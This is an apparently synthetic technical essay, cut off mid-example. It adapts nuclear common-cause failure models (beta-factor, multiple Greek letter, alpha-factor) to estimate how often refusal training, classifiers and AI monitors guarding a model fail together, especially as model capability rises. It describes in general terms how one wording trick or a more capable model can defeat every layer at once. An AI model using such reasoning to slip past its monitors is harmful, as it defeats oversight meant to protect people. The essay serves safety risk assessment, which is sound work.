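# Common-cause failure models (beta-factor, multiple Greek letter, alpha-factor) applied to AI safeguards that weaken as model capability rises

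## Layered AI safeguards and failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail from one shared cause within the period that matters. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry worry about such failures because they defeat redundancy, the practice of installing extra components so that the system survives when one breaks. A second backup pump adds little protection if the same flood can stop both. Reliability engineers estimate how often common-cause failures happen with simple models, the best known of which are the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models.

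AI developers also rely on redundancy. A safeguard here is any measure for stopping a harmful act by or through an AI model, and developers use several on the same model because no single one is reliable enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends this practice, which it calls defence in depth, and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although each sometimes fails. It adds that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself. How much protection the safeguards provide together depends heavily on how often they fail at the same time.

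### Three safeguards around one model

Suppose a company offers an AI model that can write and run code. Three safeguards are meant to stop a malicious user from using it to break into a hospital's network. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse such requests. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, reads every request and answer and blocks those it takes for part of an attack. A monitor, another AI model, follows the log of the guarded model's actions and halts the session if they look like an intrusion. The break-in goes ahead only if the model complies, the classifier lets the exchange through and the monitor doesn't halt the session, all in the same attempt.

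Engineers call each occasion on which a system needs its safeguards a demand. For a sprinkler system, a demand is a fire, and a blocked pipe matters only when there is one. For an AI model's safeguards, the demands are the harmful attempts, so a failure probability "per demand" is measured over those attempts only, not over the millions of harmless requests the model also handles.

Suppose that each safeguard fails on one demand in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same demand is

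0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. With ten thousand attempts a year, the company should expect one successful break-in per century. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product rule for layers around generative systems, and attaches the same condition to it: the layers must fail independently.

The condition carries nearly all the weight. In general, the probability that three safeguards A, B and C all fail is

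P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

An analyst can use 0.01 for the second and third factors only if the safeguards fail independently. But the attempts that reach the classifier are not a random sample, because they have already got past refusal training. Whatever got them past it may also get them past the classifier.

Suppose instead that one attempt in a thousand uses a wording that defeats all three safeguards. On all other attempts the safeguards fail independently, each slightly less than 1% of the time, so that each still fails on 1% of attempts overall. All three now fail together on about one attempt in a thousand, which is a thousand times the product of their individual failure rates and means ten break-ins a year instead of one a century. Once refusal training has failed, the classifier fails about 11% of the time rather than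 1%, and once both have failed, the monitor fails about 93% of the time. A company that tested each safeguard separately would not detect the problem, because each would still have a failure rate of 1%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1, and the nine extra techniques add no protection. A single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be ten times safer than these ten perfectly correlated techniques combined.

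### Where a shared cause sits in a fault tree

Safety engineers usually set out this kind of reasoning as a fault tree. The analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works down to the component failures that could produce it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on an expert workshop). Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it has failed, while an OR gate needs just one failure. An event tree works forward from a starting event, such as a harmful request, through the success or failure of each safeguard. The first large-scale use of both was in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975.

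For the three safeguards, the top event is the break-in, and beneath it sits an AND gate with three inputs. Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that suffice for the top event minimal cut sets, and this tree has only one, with three members. The wording trick changes the tree. Each safeguard can now fail for its own reasons or because of the trick, so an OR gate goes above each of the three, with the trick as an input to all of them. This creates a second minimal cut set, and it has a single member. In the numbers above, the three-member set contributes less than one in a million to the probability of a break-in and the one-member set contributes one in a thousand. Making the separate failures rarer would hardly help. (A fuller tree also includes causes that take out two safeguards and leave the third to fail by itself.)

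### What counts as a common cause

The common-cause models cover only some shared causes. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling these failures, gives the standard definition, which requires both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason a component fails. The coupling factor is the property or circumstance that exposes several components to the same root cause. If damp gets into the motors of two pumps and both stop, the damp is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the pumps share a room and a design with poor seals. If one pump were in a dry room, the damp would stop only the other. In the AI example, the wording trick is the root cause. The coupling factor might be that the company trained all three safeguards on the same collection of known attacks, which lacked this one.

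Engineers model many known dependences as separate events in the fault tree. If two pumps share a power supply, for example, the loss of that supply gets its own event. The common-cause models cover the remaining dependence, where components fail together through causes the analyst has not modelled explicitly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) likewise limits common-cause failures to those with shared root causes whose mechanisms do not appear explicitly in the fault or event trees. What counts as a common-cause failure therefore depends partly on how much detail the analyst has put into the tree. A crash of the one server that hosts both the classifier and the monitor would belong in the tree, while the common-cause model would cover a weakness in the training data of both safeguards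 that nobody has thought of.

To apply any of the models, the analyst must also choose a common-cause group, a set of *m* components treated as vulnerable to the same causes of failure. The NRC still uses the definition in NUREG/CR-5485, under which members are usually similar in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and have a high potential to fail from the same cause. Choosing the group takes judgement, and analysts can also be too cautious. In the document that uses this definition, the NRC warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, and it names the choice of groups as one of two areas where its staff have discussed revising the guidance. Refusal training, a classifier and a monitor have the same mission and guard the same model, but they work quite differently, so it isn't obvious that they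 form a group in the sense that two identical pumps do.

### Rising capability as the shared cause

The guarded model's growing capability is a more worrying candidate for a shared cause than a wording trick, because it affects every demand rather than only some. Capability, written θ, here means only the model's ability at tasks that matter for the harm in question. For the break-in, these include finding weaknesses in software, writing code that exploits them and avoiding detection.

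Each of the three safeguards might weaken as θ rises. Developers commonly train refusals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Dung and Mai point out that raters cannot give accurate feedback on work far enough beyond their skill, so they may approve an answer whose danger they cannot see. A classifier learns from examples of harmful text, and a more able model may do the same harm in ways that look nothing like those examples. A monitor less able than the model it watches may read a log of actions without understanding their combined effect. In the terms of NUREG/CR-5485, the root cause would be capability beyond what the safeguards were fit to handle, and the coupling factor would be that all three guard the same model.

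Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but the claim that all safeguards weaken together as capability rises is an assumption, and evidence is needed to show how far it holds. It may not hold fully, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising and refusing disguised requests, and developers can retrain classifiers and replace an old monitor with a stronger one when they release a new model.

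Dung and Mai's own analysis partly supports the premise. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing a model so that it does not cause harm, against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition was extreme or sudden growth in capability. They judged four techniques vulnerable to it and two not. They mark the seventh, a proposed non-agentic system called Scientist AI, as unclear in their summary table but count it as vulnerable in their text. On their account, human feedback fails when the model's *level* of capability exceeds what people can judge. Feedback from another AI model is at risk when the *gap" between the two models becomes too wide, which a developer might prevent by improving the evaluator at the same pace. Dung and Mai call the exercise highly exploratory. It also leaves out classifiers and monitors, so it covers only refusal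 training among the three safeguards in the example.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that an attacker's capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection. If so, the same improvement makes a break-in both more feasible and harder to catch, and a single number θ can summarise both effects tolerably well. This argument too rests on a judgement about likely correlations and not on a measurement of safeguards.

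*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that defences around one language model tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some harmful requests were easier than others to get past the undefended model. But the test kept the guarded model fixed, and failures can coincide at one level of capability without the safeguards weakening as capability rises. Safeguards can also all weaken as capability rises and still fail independently at each level.

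Common-cause models are also difficult to apply here because they are meant for causes that the analyst has not modelled explicitly. By the logic of NUREG/CR-5485, an analyst who can identify capability as the cause, measure it and say how each safeguard responds to it should model it directly and use a common-cause parameter only for the remaining causes. Otherwise, the parameter has to include the effect of capability along with everything else.

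### Quantitative AI risk modelling in 2026

Few people who model AI risk are in a position to do the former. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Jackson and colleagues' report, based on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, has similar findings. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but does not define them, and the report says there is no consensus on what they are. Specialists also do not agree on which risks call for fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables with explicit conditional probabilities between them).

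Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption the report calls "rarely justified". Part of the reason is the work involved in modelling dependence, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five. Common-cause models look attractive because they describe the dependence within a group with a few numbers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which covers gates for the actions of AI agents, mentions the beta factor as the way reliability engineering handles dependence. However, Jackson and colleagues caution that parameters added to represent dependence can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

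Another objection is that fault trees suit AI badly. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, observe that analysts can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but cannot split a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. This objection is strongest against a fault tree of the guarded model's inner workings. A classifier and a monitor are separate components, so an analyst can easily place them under an AND gate. The objection is still serious for these components because their failure probabilities may depend on what the guarded model can do, and therefore change with every new release.

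Nuclear analysts estimate common-cause parameters from decades of records of pumps, valves and generators that failed, alone or together. AI has no comparable record. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented. They suggest partial substitutes, such as testing single components of a risk model against controlled experiments. Because data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. But if three safeguards each have a 0.01 probability of failing, the probability that all three fail can vary by four orders of magnitude, from one in a million to one in a hundred, depending only on how dependent the failures are.

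Estimating the probability that a stack of AI safeguards will fail raises two questions. The first is whether common-cause failure models, which engineers built for groups of similar pumps and valves, can represent dependence between safeguards that arises from the capability of the AI system they guard. The second is what the parameters of these failure models mean without the operating records that engineers normally use to estimate them.

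## How the three models divide a failure probability

A safeguard that fails on one harmful attempt in a hundred has a total failure probability, Q_t, of 0.01, whether it always fails alone or always fails together with the other safeguards. Common-cause models divide Q_t into parts according to how many other safeguards fail in the same event. The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models are all versions of the basic parameter model. They differ in how finely they divide Q_t and in the ratios they use to describe the parts.

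### The basic parameter model

In a group of three components, A, B and C, component A can fail alone, in a shared event with B only, in one with C only, or in one with both. If these possibilities are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to the probability that A fails. The same is true for B and C. The group has seven distinct failure events (three single failures, three pairs and one triple), and in principle each has its own probability.

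The symmetry assumption cuts the seven numbers to three. The analyst treats the components as exchangeable, so that the probability of an event depends on how many components it fails and not on which ones. Each single failure then has probability Q_1, each pair Q_2 and the triple Q_3, which gives

Q_t = Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3.

The 2 appears because A belongs to two pairs. Q_2 is the probability of a shared event that fails one named pair, such as A and B. The probability that some pair fails is 3Q_2. In a group of m components, A belongs to (m−1 choose k−1) sets of size k, where "n choose r" is the number of ways of picking r things out of n. For four components the sum is therefore Q_t = Q_1 + 3Q_2 + 3Q_3 + Q_4.

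Symmetry is a natural assumption for three pumps of the same make, but a doubtful one for refusal training, a classifier and a monitor, which probably have different failure rates.

The model lumps all the shared causes together (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013, *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*).

To find the probability that all three components fail, the analyst lists the combinations of events that would do it. There are three kinds. Each component can fail separately, with probability Q_1³. A shared event can fail two components while the third fails by itself, which can happen in three ways and contributes 3Q_1Q_2. Or a single event can fail all three. Together,

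P(all three fail) ≈ Q_1³ + 3Q_1Q_2 + Q_3.

Two different pair events, say A with B and A with C, could also in theory happen on the same demand. This would add 3Q_2² to the failure probability, which is tiny when Q_2 is small. In *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a paper from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Stott, Britton and colleagues describe such combinations as having "questionable validity" and suggest defining the pair events as mutually exclusive, which removes the term.

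Both formulas rely on the rare-event approximation. The exact probability that X or Y happens is P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y), and the approximation drops the last term. If two independent causes each fail a component with probability 0.005, the sum is 0.01 and the exact answer is 0.009975, a negligible error. If each has probability 0.3, the sum is 0.6 and the exact answer is 0.51. Nuclear components usually fail rarely enough for the approximation to work well. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) uses a representative figure of about one failure to start per 450 demands for emergency diesel generators. An AI safeguard attacked by skilled people could fail far more often than that, and the analyst would then have to use the exact expressions.

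### The beta-factor model

The Reactor Safety Study put numbers on shared failures in 1975, though Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of its procedure "extremely weak". Stott and colleagues, who quote him in their short history of the field, credit the beta-factor model to Fleming in the same year. It has a single common-cause parameter, β, the fraction of a component's failure probability that is due to shared causes, and a single drastic assumption, that every shared event fails the whole group. For three components this means

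Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t, Q_2 = 0 and Q_3 = βQ_t,

and so

P(all three fail) ≈ βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)³.

With Q_t = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.0005, or 500 times the one in a million that independence would give. At ten thousand harmful attempts a year, the company should expect five successful break-ins. The beta-factor model also describes the wording trick that defeats all three safeguards on one attempt in a thousand. In that case β = 0.1, because the trick contributes 0.001 to each safeguard's total failure probability of 0.01.

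Even a very small β matters, because the shared term exceeds the independent term once β is above about Q_t², which here is 0.0001. If one failure in ten thousand has a shared cause, the probability that all three safeguards fail is twice the independent product. This threshold falls as the individual safeguards improve, and no realistic testing programme could show that β is below it.

Adding components soon stops helping, because the formula for *n* components is βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)ⁿ and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

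| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000590 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

The second safeguard cuts the probability of total failure by a factor of 17. The third cuts it by a further 15%, and the fourth by less than 0.2%. However many safeguards the company adds, the probability cannot fall below βQ_t, or 0.0005. Halving β would halve this minimum, but making independent failures rarer would not change it.

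This result depends partly on an assumption. The table keeps β fixed and assumes that every shared event that defeats the old safeguards also defeats each new one. A fourth safeguard of a different kind might survive some of these events, which would lower the floor. The beta-factor model has no parameter for this, so the table is best read as showing what happens when a company adds more safeguards of the same kind.

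Nuclear analysts in the United States have largely stopped using the beta-factor model. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, plant operators have replaced it with the multiple Greek letter model, although it can still be useful where information on common-cause failures is "limited or unavailable". It lasted longer in Britain, where Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, describe it as the normal approach for advanced gas-cooled reactors, with a separate scoring procedure, the Unified Partial Method, to set the value of β. AI developers have hardly any records of safeguards failing together, so by the NRC's reasoning the beta-factor model would be the obvious one to start with.

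### The multiple Greek letter model

The multiple Greek letter model drops the assumption that shared events always fail the whole group. It keeps β and adds a letter for each further component. Suppose component A has failed:

- β is the probability that the cause also fails at least one other component.
- γ is the probability that it fails at least two others, given that it fails at least one.
- δ is the probability that it fails at least three others, given that it fails at least two.

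The multiple Greek letter model uses β and γ for a group of three components and adds δ for a group of four. In a group of three with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.6, 100 failures of component A would divide on average into 95 in which A fails alone, 2 in which one other component also fails, and 3 in which all three fail.

The basic parameters follow directly. A fails alone with probability (1 − β)Q_t, which is Q_1. It fails with exactly one other component with probability β(1 − γ)Q_t, but that figure covers two pairs, A with B and A with C, and so equals 2Q_2. It fails with both others with probability βγQ_t. Hence

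Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t, Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q_t and Q_3 = βγQ_t.

In a group of four, the same reasoning gives Q_2 = ⅓β(1 − γ)Q_t, Q_3 = ⅓βγ(1 − δ)Q_t and Q_4 = βγδQ_t. Q_2 and Q_3 have a divisor of 3 because A belongs to three pairs and three triples.

If γ and δ equal 1, every shared event causes all the safeguards in the group to fail, and the multiple Greek letter model reduces to the beta-factor model. A group of two has no γ, so the two models are identical.

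The extra letters fix the weakness in the table above. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.6, a shared event fails all three safeguards with probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0003. If a fourth safeguard also failed in 60% of those events, the floor would drop to 0.00018, a useful gain but far less than the hundredfold improvement expected under independence. Each letter's value depends on the size of the group, so parameters borrowed from a group of a different size may be wrong. The β for four components is generally higher than the β for three of them, because each component's failure can be shared with one more component.

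### The alpha-factor model

The Greek letters describe failures from the position of one component. The alpha factors describe them from the position of the event. When something in the group fails, α_1 is the probability that exactly one component fails in that event, α_2 that exactly two fail, and so on up to α_m. The alphas add up to 1. For three components, single failures happen with total probability 3Q_1, pair failures with 3Q_2 and triple failures with Q_3, so

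α_1 = 3Q_1/S, α_2 = 3Q_2/S and α_3 = Q_3/S, where S = 3Q_1 + 3Q_2 + Q_3.

The two positions give different numbers for the same facts. An event that fails all three components counts once in α_3, but it appears in the failure history of A, of B and of C. To get from alphas back to probabilities for a component, the analyst has to weight each event by the number of components it fails:

Q_k = k/(m−1 choose k−1) × (α_k/α_t) × Q_t,

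where α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + ... + mα_m is the average number of components that fail per event. For three components this comes to

Q_1 = (α_1/α_t)Q_t, Q_2 = (α_2/α_t)Q_t and Q_3 = 3(α_3/α_t)Q_t.

Since the three alphas must sum to 1, only two of them are free. With Q_t, the alpha-factor model therefore has three free parameters, the same number as the basic parameter and multiple Greek letter models, and the analyst can convert between these three models without losing information. Converting to the beta-factor model loses information because it has only two parameters.

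Stott and colleagues credit the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor methods to 1985 work by Mosleh and others. In 1988, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, set out the methods in a joint guide, NUREG/CR-4780. NUREG/CR-5485 updated that guide in 1998.

### Staggered and simultaneous testing

Anyone who looks up the alpha-factor model in the NRC handbook will find different formulas for three components:

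Q_1 = α_1Q_t, Q_2 = ½α_2Q_t and Q_3 = α_3Q_t.

These are the formulas for staggered testing. Most demands on standby equipment in a nuclear plant are tests, which plants schedule in two ways. Under simultaneous testing, which the nuclear literature calls non-staggered, staff test all the components in one session. Under staggered testing, they test the components one at a time, for example pump A on the 1st of the month, B on the 11th and C on the 21st. If the pump they are testing fails, they check the others immediately.

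The testing schedule affects how many shared failures the staff will see. With simultaneous testing, they have one chance a month to detect a shared failure of all three pumps. With staggered testing they have three, because a test of any pump would reveal it, while only a test of A can reveal a failure of A alone. Over a month of staggered tests, the staff have k chances to detect an event that fails k particular components. Large events therefore appear more often in the records relative to single failures, and the formula for Q_k corrects for this by dropping the factor k, which also removes α_t. In this version, α_1 equals 1 − β, α_2 equals β(1 − γ) and α_3 equals βγ, so the staggered alphas are the same fractions as in the multiple Greek letter model.

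If an analyst puts the same alphas into both sets of formulas, the results differ considerably. Single failures usually dominate, so α_t is close to 1, and the simultaneous formula gives a value of Q_3 nearly three times as high. Degonish works through US data on emergency diesel generators, in which one complete shared failure to start stands against about 145 single failures. For a pair of generators, these counts give an α_2 of about 0.0068. With the representative failure probability of 0.00222, the probability that both fail to start from a shared cause is about 0.000030 if the counts came from simultaneous tests and about 0.000015 if they came from staggered ones. (Degonish's own table of final probabilities, which also includes prior data, shows much less of a gap. The simultaneous entries there seem to have lost the factor k: the stated formula gives twice the printed value.)

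The right formula depends on how the data were collected, which the records often don't show. For diesel generators the answer is fairly clear, since US plants test them one at a time to keep backup power available and have to follow up on the others when one fails. For much other equipment it is a guess. Stott and colleagues found that analysts on NASA's Constellation programme had instead been choosing the formula based on how engineers would test the new hardware. A design with staggered tests then came out safer than one without, although both calculations used the same nuclear data. Stott and colleagues consider this difference an artefact and recommend using the formulas for simultaneous testing throughout. They accept that staggering may have real benefits, for example if different people carry out each test and so don't repeat one another's mistakes, but none of the formulas includes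 such an effect.

The formulas for simultaneous testing suit AI safeguards much better. A harmful attempt is an unplanned demand on refusal training, the classifier and the monitor at once, and Degonish cites an NRC white paper for the view that simultaneous testing is a good surrogate for such a demand. An event that defeats all three safeguards has one chance to appear per attempt. Staggered testing also depends on failures that persist, and a classifier that lets one attempt through may stop the next. A seized pump, by contrast, stays seized until somebody tests it, so three tests on different days are three chances to find the same breakdown.

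The formulas apply only if testers test every safeguard on every attempt, including attempts that another safeguard has already stopped. If the model refuses a request, the monitor has no actions to read, so testers would need to find out what the monitor would have done had the model complied, perhaps by running the monitor on a version of the model without refusal training. Testing each safeguard on a separate set of attacks resembles staggered testing without the follow-up checks, and gives little information about which failures the safeguards share.

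### One set of counts in all three models

Suppose testers run 10,000 harmful attempts against all three safeguards. They find 285 failures of one safeguard alone, 3 shared events in which two safeguards fail and 3 in which all three fail. That makes 291 events and 285 + 6 + 9 = 300 component failures, or 100 per safeguard, so Q_t is 0.01.

Testers have to investigate the cause of a joint failure before they can call it shared. If three safeguards each fail on 1% of attempts (Q_t = 0.01), chance alone would make two of them fail on the same attempt about three times in 10,000, and each coincidence should count as two single failures. The problem is less acute in the setting that Troffaes and colleagues use, where components break down at random moments and are repaired immediately, because two independent breakdowns never happen at the same instant. An analyst who counted every joint failure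 as shared would estimate β at about 0.02 for the three safeguards, even if they were independent. If each independent safeguard failed 30% of the time, the same mistake would give a β of 0.51.

Once the coincidences are accounted for, we can calculate the basic parameters from the counts. Any one of the three safeguards can fail alone, so Q_1 = 285/(3 × 10,000) = 0.0095. The safeguards form three pairs, so Q_2 = 3/(3 × 10,000) = 0.0001. They form one triple, so Q_3 = 3/10,000 = 0.0003.

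Shared events caused 15 of the 300 component failures, so the beta factor is β = 15/300 = 0.05. The multiple Greek letter model has the same β, and because 9 of those 15 failures came from events that failed all three safeguards, γ = 9/15 = 0.6. The alpha factors use counts of events instead of component failures, which gives α_1 = 285/291 = 0.9794 and α_2 = α_3 = 3/291 = 0.0103.

| Model | Q_1 | Q_2 | Q_3 | All three fail |
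|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Beta factor | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.000501 |
| Multiple Greek letter | 0.0095 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.000304 |
| Alpha factor, simultaneous formulas | 0.0095 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.000304 |
| Alpha factor, staggered formulas (wrong here) | 0.0098 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.000106 |

The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models agree exactly, as they should. An analyst can also go directly from one to the other. For three components and simultaneous testing,

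β = (2α_2 + 3α_3)/α_t and γ = 3α_3/(2α_2 + 3α_3).

With the alphas above, these formulas give β = 0.05 and γ = 0.6. Conversely, α_1, α_2 and α_3 are in the proportions (1 − β) : β(1 − γ)/2 : βγ/3, or 0.95 : 0.01 : 0.01 in this case. Although there were as many triple events as pair events, γ is 0.6 rather than 0.5 because each triple event contributed three component failures and each pair event only two.

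The beta-factor model puts the probability that all three safeguards fail about 65% too high, because it treats pair events as though they had defeated all three. Engineers often call this conservative, which is correct for a system that needs only one working component. If the company's safety case requires at least *two* of the three safeguards to work, however, the model underestimates the risk. The probability of not meeting that requirement is about 3Q_1² + 3Q_2 + Q_3, which is 0.00087 with the full set of parameters and 0.00077 with the beta factor. The beta-factor figure is lower because the model counts the 15 shared component failures as five events of three failures each, when there were really six events, any one of which would have breached the requirement.

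Applying the staggered formulas to these counts causes the largest error, an underestimate by a factor of nearly three. It is also the easiest to make, because calculating the alphas looks the same and only the last step differs.

The models' estimates differ much more when data are sparse. Troffaes and colleagues borrow an example with four components and 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. If the components were tested simultaneously, these counts represent 37 component failures, 2 of them shared, so β is 2/37, or about 0.054. If Q_t is 0.01, the beta-factor model gives a probability of 0.00054 that all four fail. The same counts give zero for γ, α_3 and α_4, and leave δ undefined because no event involved three or more components. In the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, all four can then fail only if separate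 failure events coincide, so the probability is more than two thousand times lower.

I would not put much trust in either figure. One pair failure is not enough evidence that shared events disable every safeguard, and triple failures could still happen even though none appeared in 36 events.

Analysts usually fill such gaps by combining the counts with a prior distribution.

### Why the nuclear guidance prefers alpha factors

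NUREG/CR-5485 recommends the alpha-factor model, and the NRC uses it in its own plant models. The reasons for choosing it over the multiple Greek letter model are practical, since the two are mathematically equivalent.

Analysts can estimate alphas from event counts alone. To estimate Q_2 or Q_3 directly, they need to know how many demands the components faced. Stott and colleagues note that the nuclear database does not record this number, so analysts have to reconstruct it from plant records and assumptions about testing. Each alpha is a ratio of event counts, so the number of demands cancels out. The Greek letters are harder to obtain directly, and the NRC calculates them from the alphas.

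The alpha-factor model also makes uncertainty easier to state accurately, because it counts each event once. The estimate γ = 9/15 comes from only six shared events, although its denominator is 15. The three failures in a triple event are not separate pieces of evidence, and an analyst who treats them as separate will be too confident in the estimate.

Troffaes and colleagues also stress the advantage of keeping Q_t separate from the alphas in the alpha-factor model. Engineers can then estimate Q_t from data on how often single components fail, which is usually plentiful, and the alphas from data on how often components fail together, which is usually very scarce.

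AI developers would gain less from the first of these advantages, because a company that runs its own attacks knows how many it ran and could estimate Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3 directly. The separation of Q_t from the alphas is more tempting, because a company could measure the alphas once, in an expensive joint test of all its safeguards, and then update only Q_t with cheap separate tests for each new model. This shortcut is sound only if the alphas stay the same as Q_t rises. In all these formulas, Q_2 and Q_3 are proportional to Q_t when the ratios are fixed, so if each safeguard began to fail twice as often, the estimated probability of a shared failure would double.

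## What a shared capability level does to the parameters

If three safeguards fail independently at each level of capability, and a rise in capability makes each fail twice as often, all three will fail together eight times as often, not twice as often. To see what the common-cause parameters mean here, we can derive the rate of joint failures directly from capability, then work out what an analyst would conclude from the failure counts alone.

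### From capability to joint failures

Suppose three identical safeguards each fail on a demand with probability q(θ) at capability θ. Suppose also that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once θ is fixed, the failure of one gives no information about whether the others will fail.

If θ varies, the total failure probability of a safeguard is the average of q(θ) over the values that θ takes. The usual notation for such an average is E, for expectation, so

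Q_t = E[q(θ)].

At any single level of capability, all three fail with probability q(θ)³. Averaging over the levels gives

P(all three fail) = E[q(θ)³].

An analyst who assumed independence would calculate Q_t³ instead, which cubes the average when the correct procedure is to average the cubes. The average of the cubes is never the smaller of the two. For any value of q,

q³ − Q_t³ − 3Q_t²(q − Q_t) = (q − Q_t)²(q + 2Q_t),

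and the right-hand side cannot be negative, since it is a square times a sum of probabilities. Now average both sides over θ. The term 3Q_t²(q − Q_t) disappears, because q is equal to Q_t on average, and what remains is

E[q³] − Q_t³ = E[(q − Q_t)²(q + 2Q_t)] ≥ 0.

The two are equal only if q never varies. For two safeguards, E[q²] = Q_t² + Var(q), so the probability that both fail exceeds the independent product by the variance of q.

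Nothing here requires the safeguards to weaken as capability rises. If all three got better at the same rate, the inequality would be the same. It depends on q varying, and on all three safeguards sharing the variation. A developer who retrained them so well that q stayed at 0.01 for every new model would face no dependence from capability, however fast capability rose. (Safeguards that respond differently to θ can behave quite differently, because one may be strong where another is weak.)

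### The same structure in redundant software

Software engineers worked through this problem in the 1980s. To make flight-control software more reliable, they considered having separate teams each write a program to the same specification and letting the programs vote on each output. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. They imagine a population of programmers and define, for each input, the proportion whose programs would get that input wrong. They call this proportion the intensity of coincident errors. If the engineers draw programs from the population at random, then on any given input the programs fail independently, each with a probability equal to the intensity. But some inputs are harder than others, so the intensity varies, and over all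 inputs the failures are dependent. Put capability in place of the input and q(θ) in place of the intensity, and the formulas above follow. (Eckhardt and Lee use the letter θ for the intensity itself. Here it always means capability.)

They prove that the programs fail independently overall only if the intensity is constant across all inputs, except those with zero probability of arising. They think this is unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where both coins share the same condition and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. Although neither coin affects the other, the shared condition raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

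When failures are rare, the gap can be far larger than the one between 0.26 and 0.25. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs defeat no programs, the hardest defeat 10% of them, and a single program fails on about two inputs in ten thousand. A system of five programs that takes a majority vote then fails about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate that five were enough.

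Eckhardt and Lee's systems fail when most of the programs fail, whereas a break-in in the AI example requires all three safeguards to fail. Applying the AND gate to the same hypothetical distribution gives a probability of about 0.00000025 that three programs all fail on one input. This is roughly 30,000 times the independent product, even though no more than one program in ten fails on any input. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warn against treating a low rate of coincident errors as a sign of independence. The variance of the intensity measures the departure from independence.

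Their result is an average over many random selections of programs. Two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Likewise, the weak spots of a particular classifier and monitor may overlap more or less than the average pair's.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the 1985 model the first major breakthrough in the probabilistic modelling of software diversity. In its hardware counterpart, a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, generalises a hardware model of this kind that Hughes published in 1987, and notes that whenever such variation is present, a redundant system will be less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently. Only components of deliberately different designs can escape this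 conclusion.

### Two levels of capability

Suppose the company offers two versions of its AI model. Nine harmful attempts in ten use the less capable version, on which each safeguard fails with probability 0.01. The rest use the more capable version, on which each fails with probability 0.5. Then

Q_t = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

and

P(all three fail) = 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125.

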